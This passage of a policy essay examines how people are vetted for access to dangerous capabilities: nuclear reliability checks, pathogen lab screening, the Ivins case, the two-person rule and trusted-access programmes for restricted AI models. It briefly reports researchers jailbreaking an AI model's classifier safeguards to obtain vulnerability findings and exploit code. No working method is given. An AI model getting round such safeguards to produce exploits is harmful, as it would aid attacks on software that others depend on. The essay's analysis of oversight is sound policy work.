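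Congress judged in 1965 that Mississippi's rule could not be fixed. The government had spent years suing registrars one county at a time, with little success. Suspending the test carried almost no risk, because a person of bad character can do very little harm with one vote. Giving up a test for access to anthrax could lead to thousands of deaths, if the test works. The director therefore has more reason than Congress had to try to fix her test. But if she cannot offer written criteria, reasons and an independent appeal, she should use only a short list of disqualifying facts, draw lots among the competent people who remain, and rely on locks and a second person in the room.

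## Keep checking people after they are admitted

Even a fair test measures applicants only as they are when they take it. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who passed two polygraph tests while spying, joined the agency in 1962. He began selling secrets in 1985, after a divorce and heavy spending had left him in debt. No examiner in 1962 could have discovered those debts. The National Research Council notes that the people accused or convicted in several major American espionage and terrorism cases had already passed screening.

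Suppose 1 person in 10,000 is dangerous when admitted, and each year another 1 in 10,000 becomes dangerous through illness, a grievance, money trouble or the effects of power. Over ten years, about 11 people in every 10,000 will be dangerous at some point, and a perfect entrance test would keep out only one of them.

But most people in trouble are harmless. NSABB, the US biosecurity advisory board, thought that when a laboratory worker behaves inappropriately, the cause is usually something temporary, such as a divorce or a death in the family. So a gatekeeper needs a way to take people off dangerous work for a while without ending their careers.

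### The nuclear programme

The US military has had such a system for nuclear weapons since the 1960s. Its Personnel Reliability Program covers service members, civilians and contractors who handle or guard the weapons, or who control the codes and equipment for using them. The Department of Defense's manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), calls a post "critical" if the holder has both access to a weapon and enough technical knowledge to misuse it without anyone noticing, as a bomber pilot or a missile officer does. Crane operators, who have access but not the knowledge, hold "controlled" posts, as do many guards. Clerks and cooks are outside the programme.

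At the end of 2016 the programme covered 10,603 people, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017). The Air Force vetted another 36,464 security staff under a separate scheme with the same essential standards.

Admission works like this:

1. Investigators check the candidate's background for a security clearance, and repeat the check every five years.
2. Medical staff go through the candidate's health records, and the commander who will decide the case reads the personnel file.
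3. The commander interviews the candidate, and explains that members must report their own problems and those of their colleagues.
4. The candidate becomes subject to drug tests. People in certain command-and-control posts also face random polygraph tests, as ClearanceJobs (2025) notes.
5. The commander judges whether the candidate is competent, emotionally stable, honest and loyal.

The last step is a character condition, which the commander must keep applying by frequently observing each member's behaviour. For reservists and others the commander seldom sees, extra interviews, credit checks and calls to a civilian employer can supplement observation. The manual's rules are also meant to separate bad luck from bad character. Unpaid debts count against a member, but less if they came from a medical emergency or a lost job. A period of emotional instability matters less if it followed a bereavement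 and is over.

A commander who has doubts about a member can suspend them for up to three months, and can extend the suspension to a year, without starting the process of removal. The commander might suspend someone whose new medicine causes drowsiness, and must suspend anyone who seems suicidal until they have had a mental health assessment. A doctor can also recommend suspension without disclosing a private reason, so a victim of sexual assault can get time away from the weapons without the commander learning why.

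Removal is more serious. The commander must give written reasons within 15 working days, and a more senior official then reviews the case. The removal stays on the person's record, but the service can reinstate them once the cause is gone. Reinstatement after a drinking problem requires treatment, a year of strict aftercare and a favourable psychological evaluation. But the reviewer belongs to the same chain of command, and the manual allows removal solely because of a commander's "loss of confidence" in someone. A commander with a grudge could abuse that phrase much as Mississippi's registrars abused "good moral character".

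The services must report each year how many people they remove and why. The physician Herbert Abrams collected the figures for 1975 to 1990, when the programme removed roughly 2% to 5% of its members a year, often for misusing drugs or alcohol. At 3% a year, about a quarter of the people certified today would be removed within ten years.

Many people who fail the checks are later judged acceptable. In early 2016 the Air Force reviewed 3,167 security staff whom the programme had removed or turned away, and 2,628 of them (83%) regained eligibility. This suggests that most had temporary problems, such as an injury, or had failed rules that were stricter than necessary. But the Air Force was struggling to find enough qualified guards, which may have made the reviewers lenient.

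None of these numbers measures how many disasters the programme has prevented, and it has certainly missed misconduct. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that dozens of missile-launch officers at a base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating. Investigators found out by accident during an inquiry into drugs. The officers were all certified as reliable and had a duty to report one another, but they kept quiet. GAO reports that official reviews that year also found that frequent inspections left nuclear units more concerned with passing the next one than with whether their people were reliable. Inspectors now spend less time auditing records and more time asking staff what they would do in a given situation.

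### Records checks in pathogen laboratories

The federal check on people who work with dangerous pathogens, called a security risk assessment, is much narrower. An applicant gives fingerprints and answers questions about matters such as convictions, drug use and mental health history. The FBI then searches its databases for disqualifying facts, and the applicant can appeal a refusal. The FBI automatically receives an alert if an approved person is later arrested. By 2009 it had also begun checking the names of approved people against its databases about every six months. Approval now lasts three years.

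The Federal Select Agent Program reports that 8,902 people had approval at the end of 2024. It refused 18 people that year, within the usual range of 10 to 30. Four of them appealed, and none succeeded.

| Reason for refusal, 2024 | People |
|---|---|
| Being in the United States unlawfully | 7 |
| Conviction for a crime that carries more than a year in prison | 6 |
| Unlawful drug use | 3 |
| Being under indictment for such a crime | 1 |
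| An official finding of serious mental illness or incapacity | 1 |

Seven of the 18 failed because of their status, and most of the others failed because of something on record. Drug use is the ground closest to character, but it is weak evidence of malice. The U.S. Code has another category for anyone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of being a foreign agent or of knowing involvement with terrorists. That category at least concerns what a person intends. Ruth, the microbiologist with the murderous grudge, could still renew her approval every three years until she retired.

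Laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents must also assess their staff themselves, but only 119 of the 230 laboratories registered in 2024 held any of these agents. Accidents seem to be far more common than crimes. In 2024, laboratories, most of them unregistered, reported 273 releases, 231 of which exposed workers, though nobody fell ill. They also reported nine losses, nearly all caused by poor record-keeping, and no thefts. The lack of reported thefts is not very reassuring, since a thief could take a trace of bacteria and grow more elsewhere without changing the inventory.

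### Bruce Ivins

Bruce Ivins worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, for more than 25 years. He held a security clearance, and he helped the FBI examine the anthrax letters of 2001. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him with sending the letters. The FBI concluded that he had acted alone and closed the case in 2010.

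A panel led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff studied Ivins's psychiatric records with a court's permission. It reported in 2010 that he had a long history of mental illness, had stalked women, and had broken into houses belonging to a student sorority with which he was obsessed. In 2000 he told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman who had worked with him. The panel concluded that he should never have had a clearance. It also said that the army could have discovered much of this if it had followed up on the forms Ivins signed to let officials see his medical records.

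A telephone call to someone who had treated him might have stopped him in 2001. The list of disqualifying facts apparently would not have, since he was a citizen with no convictions and nobody had committed him to an institution.

However, the panel already knew whom the FBI blamed when it opened the files, and anyone's past looks more ominous after five deaths. A rule against everyone with a psychiatric diagnosis would turn away many harmless people and discourage others from getting treatment. But stalking, burglary and planning to poison somebody are actions, and they are much rarer than mental illness. A director can act on them without knowing the diagnosis.

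Ivins never stood trial, and the scientific evidence against him is weaker than the FBI first suggested. The spores in the letters shared several unusual mutations with spores in a flask in his care. In 2011 a National Research Council committee agreed that the flask could have been the source, but said that the science alone could not settle where the spores came from. In 2014 congressional auditors criticised the statistical basis of the genetic tests. More than a hundred people may have had access to material from the flask, and some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have made so much dried powder unnoticed. The FBI also relied on other evidence, including his long hours alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the letters went out. But it had earlier pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, for years, and in 2008 the government agreed to pay him a settlement worth $5.8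 million.

If Ivins was innocent, the panel used his character to explain a crime he did not commit, which should worry anyone who infers guilt from psychiatric records. But even if he was innocent, his talk of poisoning a colleague gave the army good reason to keep him away from anthrax.

### Why the biosecurity board advised against a national programme

The government asked NSABB how to make people who work with dangerous pathogens more reliable. In 2009, a year before Saathoff's panel finished its report, the board advised against requiring every laboratory to run a programme like the nuclear one.

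Its main reason was that nobody had shown that the assessments worked. Psychological tests can detect major mental illness, but the board thought it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to identify someone with malicious intent. Credit checks would cover everyone from graduate students to tenured professors, and nobody knew how to judge a person's reliability from their debts. Security clearances look into more of a person's life but usually take months.

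The board also expected a national programme to do harm. It thought the most talented young scientists, who can choose what to work on, would choose something with less paperwork. Some research might move abroad, leaving the country with fewer people to develop vaccines. The programme could also isolate the researchers it covered from other scientists, making misuse more likely. And it would protect less than the nuclear programme does, because the army can count its warheads, while most of these pathogens occur in nature.

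The advice on tests was sensible, but the board had little evidence for its predictions about scientists leaving. It also took the very low failure rate in the federal check as a sign that laboratories were screening people well, but a low rate alone cannot show that. No one had briefed the board on what the anthrax investigation had revealed about personnel checks.

NSABB wanted to rely on laboratory heads, rather than a national programme, to know their staff and keep track of their work. It recommended calling previous employers rather than relying on letters of reference. The board also said that staff should be able to withdraw from the work temporarily when they are ill or under stress, without stigma, and should report colleagues who worry them. It wanted protection for people who report in good faith, and safeguards against malicious reports.

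It hoped that close-knit teams would make such reports more likely. But the missile officers in Montana were close-knit too, and loyalty probably helped keep them quiet. A technician will more readily report a friend if the likely result is a month's leave rather than the end of a career, which is a good argument for copying the military's system of suspensions.

The board did not object to laboratories setting up their own programmes, and it suggested ranking the agents by danger. In 2012 the government began requiring staff assessments and ongoing monitoring, but only for the most dangerous agents.

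### The two-person rule

All of these checks matter less if nobody can do serious harm alone. In an American missile control centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Around the weapons, the second person must be able to recognise an unauthorised act. Under the Department of Defense manual, a person does not count as having access while a certified colleague who could detect such an act is watching. The manual also forbids pairing two people with only interim certification, because their background investigations are unfinished.

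The earlier figure of 1 in 100 million for the chance that both people in a pair are willing to misuse anthrax holds only if the two chances are independent. But a dangerous person may persuade, deceive or threaten a partner. If the partner would give way one time in a hundred, the rule makes misuse 100 times less likely instead of 10,000 times, which is still far better than any test of character described so far. Changing the pairs often and at random should help, because a plotter then has less time to influence a partner and cannot choose a weak one.

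The rule is unpopular in laboratories. People who had tried versions of it told NSABB that it used a lot of staff time and was especially hard to follow in small laboratories. If three researchers each spend 20 hours a week with live cultures, providing an observer for every hour takes another 60 hours a week, or one and a half full-time jobs. Researchers can save most of that time by doing their own experiments side by side, but they may then be too busy to watch each other. A camera is cheaper than an observer, but it may only record a theft that a colleague would have prevented.

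Requiring a second person to be present also protects the innocent. If the rule had applied at Fort Detrick in 2001, Ivins could not have worked alone at night. If he was innocent, he would have had a witness.

The rule cannot prevent someone from memorising a method and using it at home. It also does not bind an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. Harold Hering, an Air Force major, raised this problem in 1973.

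### Whether power corrupts

Unlike her technicians, the director has power over other people, and power may change how people behave. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues tested this with real money in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015). Each leader decided how much to pay themselves and their followers. Some choices gave the leader more but left the group as a whole worse off.

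In the first experiment, with 478 people, leaders abused their position more when they had more followers or more options. In the second, with 240 people, leaders who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but power corrupted them too. Leaders who had both a lot of power and high testosterone abused their position the most.

An earlier study by Katherine DeCelles and colleagues, *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), was more encouraging. It measured students' moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to their self-image. Some students wrote about a time when they had power, and others about an ordinary day. Each could then take up to ten points from a shared pool, which would run out if people took too much. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, students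 with a strong moral identity took about 5.5 and those with a weak one about 7.5. A survey of working adults found a similar pattern.

The two studies disagree about whether good character protects people from the effects of power. Bendahan's leaders controlled other people's pay, while DeCelles's students only recalled having power in a writing exercise, so Bendahan's study is probably the better guide to how a director would behave. In 2016 a large replication project, Many Labs 3, used a similar exercise to repeat a well-known experiment in which power made people worse at seeing another person's point of view, and found no such effect. This casts doubt on DeCelles's method, though it didn't test the same result. Bendahan's finding about testosterone is also uncertain, because it takes a much larger sample than 240 to show reliably that two causes work in combination.

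Both experiments involved small sums and people with no working relationship to protect. A real director has more to gain from abusing her position, but she also has a reputation to lose. Some evidence from outside the laboratory comes from diplomats at the United Nations in New York, who could ignore parking fines until late 2002. In five years they ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets. The economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel found that diplomats from very corrupt countries were by far the worst offenders, while those from Norway and Sweden had no unpaid tickets. When the city began taking away offenders' diplomatic number plates, violations fell by about 98%. The habits diplomats brought with them made a large difference while nothing else restrained them, but enforcement improved almost everyone's behaviour.

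Parking tickets and a few dollars' worth of points can help predict the ordinary abuses of a person in charge, such as exempting herself from a rule, ignoring a complaint or pushing out a critic, but they cannot show who would release anthrax. The ordinary abuses can also be dangerous in a laboratory, because the staff learn from them to keep quiet.

In the nuclear programme, commanders who certify others must be certified themselves, and a more senior official screens them. A laboratory could likewise require its director to pass the same checks as her technicians and to take a second person with her to the freezer. NSABB expected students to be reluctant to report senior scientists, and wanted laboratories to tell students in advance whom to approach. A complaint about the director should go to someone she cannot dismiss.

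## Judge a current case: access to restricted AI models

An AI company that restricts access to a model has to make the same decisions as the laboratory director, but it may have thousands of applicants whom nobody at the company will meet. It can also record everything an approved user asks the model to do, while no director can monitor a bench scientist that closely. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, both run trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users a model with fewer restrictions.

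### Why companies withhold some capabilities

Attacking and defending computer systems take the same skills. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank's engineers repair it or help thieves break in. For this reason, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the models the company sells to everyone block most security work.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5, which went on general sale, is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. These safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look dangerous.

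Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones. An agency that uses the polygraph at its sensitive setting makes the same tradeoff, but it screens people rather than requests. A trusted-access programme adds a check on people, so a security engineer who proves her identity can get answers that the classifiers would otherwise block.

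Biology raises a similar problem, since a model that helps one team design a vaccine might help another make a germ deadlier. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company has used extra safeguards in biology since July 2025, when it released the first model it rated as highly capable in that field.

All these restrictions are meant to ensure safe use. Neither company requires the calm mind that Maimonides wanted in a student, and a hot-tempered engineer can use a model's advice to repair software as well as anyone else.

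### How the programmes work

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which let invited organisations use an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive work. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Apple, Google and Nvidia among them. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access by June.

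In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older scheme for vetting security professionals, according to Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The result has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming that a flaw is real. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
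- Red Team Access is for organisations that attack computer systems with the owner's permission, to find the weak points. Each may enrol up to 75 people. The target is two weeks, but demand has made reviews slower.
- Specialized Access is for organisations that test critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. Each may enrol up to 25 people, and Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government.

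OpenAI's equivalent began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now called Daybreak. OpenAI divides it into Blue, for everyday defensive work, and Red, for advanced testing and research into flaws. A separate programme, Rosalind Biodefense, gives selected teams free use of GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model, to build tools such as early-warning systems for epidemics. OpenAI has also opened the model to some public bodies and to CEPI, an international coalition that develops vaccines.

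| | Project Glasswing | Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak | Rosalind Biodefense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Finding and fixing flaws in critical software | Authorised security work with fewer blocks | Authorised defensive security work with fewer refusals | Defences against epidemics and biological attack |
| Who may apply | Nobody; by invitation | Individuals for the lowest tier, organisations for all three | Adults and organisations for Blue, organisations for Red; some regions excluded | Research teams, charities, companies and public bodies worldwide |
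| What the company checks | How much other people depend on the organisation's software | Identity or business registration, type of work, account security; credentials for the higher tiers | Identity, intended use, account security, likely benefit to security in general | Team, project, biosecurity, control over access |
| Who decides | Anthropic; for part of June 2026, the US government too | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | OpenAI | OpenAI |
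| Monitoring | Use limited to defence | Stored data, automatic flags and human review, with some exemptions | Automatic safeguards still block some requests | OpenAI's general monitoring of biological uses |
| Appeal | No application, so nothing to appeal | Reapply after seven days | Support staff cannot override or explain a refusal | No detailed feedback; applicants may send a revised proposal |

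### What the checks can detect

Nearly all the companies' checks concern identity, employer, purpose or account security. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a passport or similar document, describes their work, and may have to take a live selfie. For Daybreak, OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, have a paid plan and register a physical security key, a small device they use to sign in. The key makes it harder for a thief to take over an approved user's account, but it doesn't restrict what that user does with the model.

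The higher tiers also require competence. An in-house team that wants Red Team Access can show this with professional certificates, published research or an edited report of an earlier test.

A few items come closer to character. Organisations that apply for Red Team Access must confirm that they have background checks in place, though these mostly reveal past conduct. A small testing firm may supply a client's reference, which is mainly evidence that the firm did the job. OpenAI lists "trust verification" as a factor it weighs, a phrase nearly as vague as Mississippi's "good moral character". The programmes therefore require status, competence and a promise to behave, but not good character.

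Suppose Ruth, the microbiologist who would like to poison a former colleague, applied to use GPT-Rosalind for research on anthrax vaccines. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* asks applicants who is involved, what they plan to do, why it matters, and how they will handle biosecurity and access. Ruth could answer all these questions truthfully and well.

It is hard to blame the companies for this, because the character tests examined earlier would probably have missed Ruth too, while wrongly rejecting many other people. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its checks will not prevent all misuse and describes them as an addition to other safeguards. A company can also see what people do with its model, and might notice if Ruth asked how to disguise a poison, so it has less need to guess beforehand what users are like.

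Monitoring has limits too. Anthropic forbids any request with "stated malicious intent", but a competent criminal would hide their intent. A request for a working attack on a water company's software looks the same whether or not the water company has agreed to a test. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, so here it still relies on their honesty. Some organisations are also exempt from data storage, which leaves much less to review. Even if a company cuts off a user at once, the user keeps any attack program that the model has already written.

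The limits on user numbers reduce risk less than they seem to, because they apply to each organisation separately. By the misuse formula, if each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing the model in a year, the chance that at least one of 75 users does so is about 0.7%. If 200 organisations each filled their 75 places, there would be 15,000 users and a 78% chance of at least one misuse. That risk may be tolerable if the usual result is a stolen database, but not if it is a power cut across a country in winter. Anthropic sensibly keeps the lowest limit and the closest review for the tier that deals with power grids, but it would also need to limit the number of organisations in that tier.

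Neither company tries to reform anyone or requires applicants to prove themselves over time. Anthropic gives people a lower tier while it considers them for a higher one, which shortens the wait, but it grants the higher tier based on credentials rather than a clean record in the lower one. This misses an opportunity, because a year of recorded requests is better evidence about a user than anything on the application form. As with Paul's practice on harmless bacteria, though, such a record shows carelessness more readily than malice.

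The programmes are weakest in how they treat people they refuse. If an applicant for Daybreak fails verification and remains ineligible, OpenAI's support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. The applicant can try again if the verification page offers another attempt. At Anthropic and in the Rosalind programme, a second application goes to the company that rejected the first. OpenAI says it receives too many Rosalind proposals to comment on each.

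Explaining a refusal in full could help a forger, but a woman whose two documents spell her name differently needs only to be told that they don't match. OpenAI removed some people from Daybreak Blue after correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of success. Of the safeguards against capture described earlier, an independent appeal is the most obviously missing.

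### The order of 12 June 2026

In June the US government imposed a much cruder condition. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report reached the government.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The department used its powers over exports, and American law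 can treat giving technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's country.

Anthropic had no reliable way to tell its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone, Americans included.

This was a pure status condition. A foreign engineer at Anthropic lost the right to use the model even if she had helped build its safeguards, while an American swindler kept that right. The swindler lost access only because the company could not tell foreign users from American ones. Tomas's passport keeps him out of the anthrax laboratory, but he might be admitted if he were a permanent resident. The June order, as Anthropic describes it, made no exception for permanent residents.

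The nationality condition was also poorly suited to the danger. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that officials feared misuse by military intelligence in China, Russia and elsewhere. Nationality is somewhat relevant to that danger, but a jailbreak works for anyone who knows it, and a foreign spy can pay an American to open an account.

It is doubtful that this jailbreak was dangerous. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own computers. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the administration had its own reasons to distrust the company, since the two were already fighting over military uses of its models. But others can easily repeat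 the comparison.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5, but not Fable, for what the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called "certain trusted partners". These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Access still depended on status, which now meant belonging to an approved organisation. The government did not reveal how it had chosen these organisations.

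The same day, OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to offer its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers whom officials had cleared. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI sent in names and the government gave feedback. It quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, who called the arrangement an "informal" licensing system with no consistent rules. Other critics warned that officials could favour some companies, and that those who lost out would have no way to appeal.

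Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that thorough safety testing was reasonable, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI also picks its customers, but an applicant it refuses can try Anthropic, whereas an applicant the government refuses has no other option in the United States. Published criteria and a way to appeal are therefore even more important when officials choose.

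Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June. In a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model. Fable returned worldwide the next day. In early July the government also lifted the limit on GPT-5.6, after the Commerce Department did more testing, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

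The main technical change in those eighteen days was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. This fix for the jailbreak did not depend on anyone's nationality. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to new models for testing.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun to draft a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. It rates how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would have scored very low on the first measure. If written criteria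 like these had existed, officials could have checked the technique against them before acting. But the scale would restrain the companies drafting it, so somebody else should set the thresholds.

### Who gets the head start

The argument for giving some users access first is that they can fix flaws before attackers find them. It is a good argument where many people depend on one organisation's software. Everyone with an iPhone, for example, benefits when Apple fixes a flaw, whether or not Apple's engineers are unusually virtuous.

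Choosing who gets access also gives an AI company a great deal of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It also points out that selective access lets the companies make money from models they consider too dangerous to sell openly. A security firm with Mythos may take customers from one without it, however good the second firm's staff are. Aspen Digital argues that no single organisation should decide who gets access, even if it means well.

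People who don't work for a large employer are the most likely to be left out. An independent tester with twenty years' experience can get Defense Access or Daybreak Blue but cannot apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red. Foreign defenders face gaps in Daybreak's coverage, and since June they have had reason to fear another order. R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* objects that tiered access keeps capable models from defenders who were not selected, without keeping them from attackers.

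The companies have tried to reduce the problem. OpenAI plans to reach small utilities through intermediaries such as security vendors, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that Anthropic created a fund of $35 million in usage credits for people who maintain open-source software, the free shared code inside most programs. These measures help, but defenders still depend on what the companies choose to give.

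The evidence so far is disappointing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings Anthropic had reported by November, of which only 217, or 0.6%, were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes. Another 1,654 findings were duplicates. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received from Anthropic's free scanning service.

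At a rate of 217 fixes in seven months, clearing the list would take about a century. The situation is probably better than that, because people may repair flaws without anyone updating the record, and many of the flaws may be minor. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic has published only a fifth of the findings. But Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough. Finding flaws has become easy, but there are too few people to check and repair them. Whoever selects defenders for such a programme should therefore ask whether they have the staff to act on what the model finds, because this affects the result more than whether they have supplied a selfie.

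### Two proposals for sharing access

The idea of giving defenders better access than attackers is older than Glasswing. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls it differential access. A developer can promote access to a capability, manage it, or deny it by default, depending partly on what the model can do. Even under the strictest approach, IAPS wants developers to give defenders an advantage.

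The report divides defenders by their role and by how good their security already is. "Keystone" defenders protect software that everyone else relies on. Others provide critical services but have weak security, as a small water company might. A third group is less critical but can make other defenders more effective. According to Lawfare, the report proposed a small coalition of keystone defenders and suggested Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which later joined Glasswing.

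This is a status condition, but unlike the June order, it has a public reason. Its weakness is that keystone defenders are mostly rich companies that could have found many of their flaws anyway. The water company has more to gain, but it would need engineers as well as a model.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose that independent public bodies, rather than developers, set the terms of access. They sort AI systems into three tiers. Anyone could use systems for learning, even anonymously. Systems for research and development would require more identification as they became more capable. Only vetted organisations could use the most powerful systems, and they would have to leave a full record of their use.

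An official would rate each system from 1 to 3 on its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the harm possible in its field of use (D), and its declared purpose and safety record (S). The system's tier is the highest of the four ratings:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A company therefore cannot put a dangerous model in the open tier by calling it educational. But the rule may be too strict for some weak systems. Toh and Jain put any system offered for operational use in aviation in the top tier, so even a basic program that helps an airline schedule its cleaners might need the same controls as Mythos.

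Their scheme would take the choice away from companies with a commercial interest, which answers Aspen Digital's complaint. It leaves open how the public body should vet people, beyond asking about legitimate need, responsibility and safeguards. The June episode suggests that handing the decision to officials helps only if they must also publish their criteria. Toh and Jain admit that restricting the best models concentrates power. They also expect some models to leak and some developers to publish theirs regardless.

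### How long a restriction lasts

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, no gatekeeper can monitor its users or cut them off. The model's built-in safeguards also offer little protection. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from one large open-weight model for less than $200.

The British government estimates that the cyber capabilities of AI models double every four months, according to IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*. If open-weight models are eight months behind the best restricted ones, any particular skill stays restricted for only eight months. The restricted models' capabilities double twice in that time, so vetted defenders always have about four times the capability of everyone else. Defenders keep this lead only if the restriction keeps moving to newer models, and each time it moves,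 attackers get the older skill.

The eight-month gap is only an illustration, and the real gap must vary by task. Kimi K2.7 had already caught up with Fable on the simple flaws in Amazon's report. OpenAI's rules seem to allow for restrictions mattering less as a model ages. A Daybreak Blue user gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but needs Red access to get fewer refusals from the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

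The value of a restriction in cybersecurity therefore depends mostly on how many repairs people finish before it runs out, and 217 repairs in seven months is a poor result. In biology a restriction may be useful for longer, because an attacker needs more than advice. He also has to obtain a culture or order DNA, and a supplier can refuse him. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first organisations in the Rosalind programme, builds software that checks DNA orders for dangerous designs, including new ones. That check works whichever model advised the buyer, so it would still protect people after the open models had caught up.

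## Decide who should control the technology itself

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training to launch Minuteman nuclear missiles. He asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The air force removed him from the training. He appealed for two years, lost his career and became a truck driver, according to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011).

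Missile officers have to pass reliability checks, but the president doesn't. A crew can confirm that an order carries the right codes, but these are a status condition. They identify the holder of an office, whatever his state of mind. In Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, Hering recalls assuming there were "some sort of checks and balances" to stop one man ordering a launch on a whim. The air force told his board of inquiry that he had no need to know whether an order was lawful.

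His question was reasonable. The president was Richard Nixon, who was reportedly drinking heavily during the Watergate scandal and once told dinner guests that he could leave the room and 70 million people would be dead 25 minutes later. Slate mentions reports that the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, privately told commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the president. The constitution lets the vice-president and cabinet take power from an unfit president, but they would have to meet and agree, and a launch takes minutes.

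The air force could reply that a president who learns of incoming missiles has no time to consult anyone, and that an enemy who expects American crews to hesitate has less to fear. That is a fair argument for letting the president retaliate alone, but it hardly supports letting him order a first strike alone, since he would usually have time to consult someone before ordering one.

The trusted-access programmes for AI leave the same gap. They check the users of a restricted model, but no comparable check applies to the people who run the company or the officials who can order it to change its rules.

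### Dangerous people in high office

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, make the case for paying attention to leaders' characters. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Dictators who were highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic helped cause some of the greatest catastrophes in history.
2. Advanced technology, including AI, would let such a person do even more harm.
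3. So it is worth trying to keep such people away from power.

Narcissistic people have an inflated sense of their own importance, psychopathic people are impulsive and care little about others, and sadistic people enjoy causing pain. Hitler and Stalin plausibly had such traits, though neither took a personality test. Biographers who know about the killings may read too much into the two men's earlier behaviour, as Saathoff's panel may have done with Bruce Ivins.

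Research on ordinary leaders is less alarming. In *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, Landay, Harms and Crede (2019) combined 92 samples and found that psychopathic tendencies had a weak positive correlation with becoming a leader, a weak negative correlation with being an effective one, and a moderate negative correlation with inspiring and developing followers. Psychologists usually call a correlation of about 0.1 weak and about 0.3 moderate. The researchers concluded that the worry about psychopathic bosses "may be overblown".

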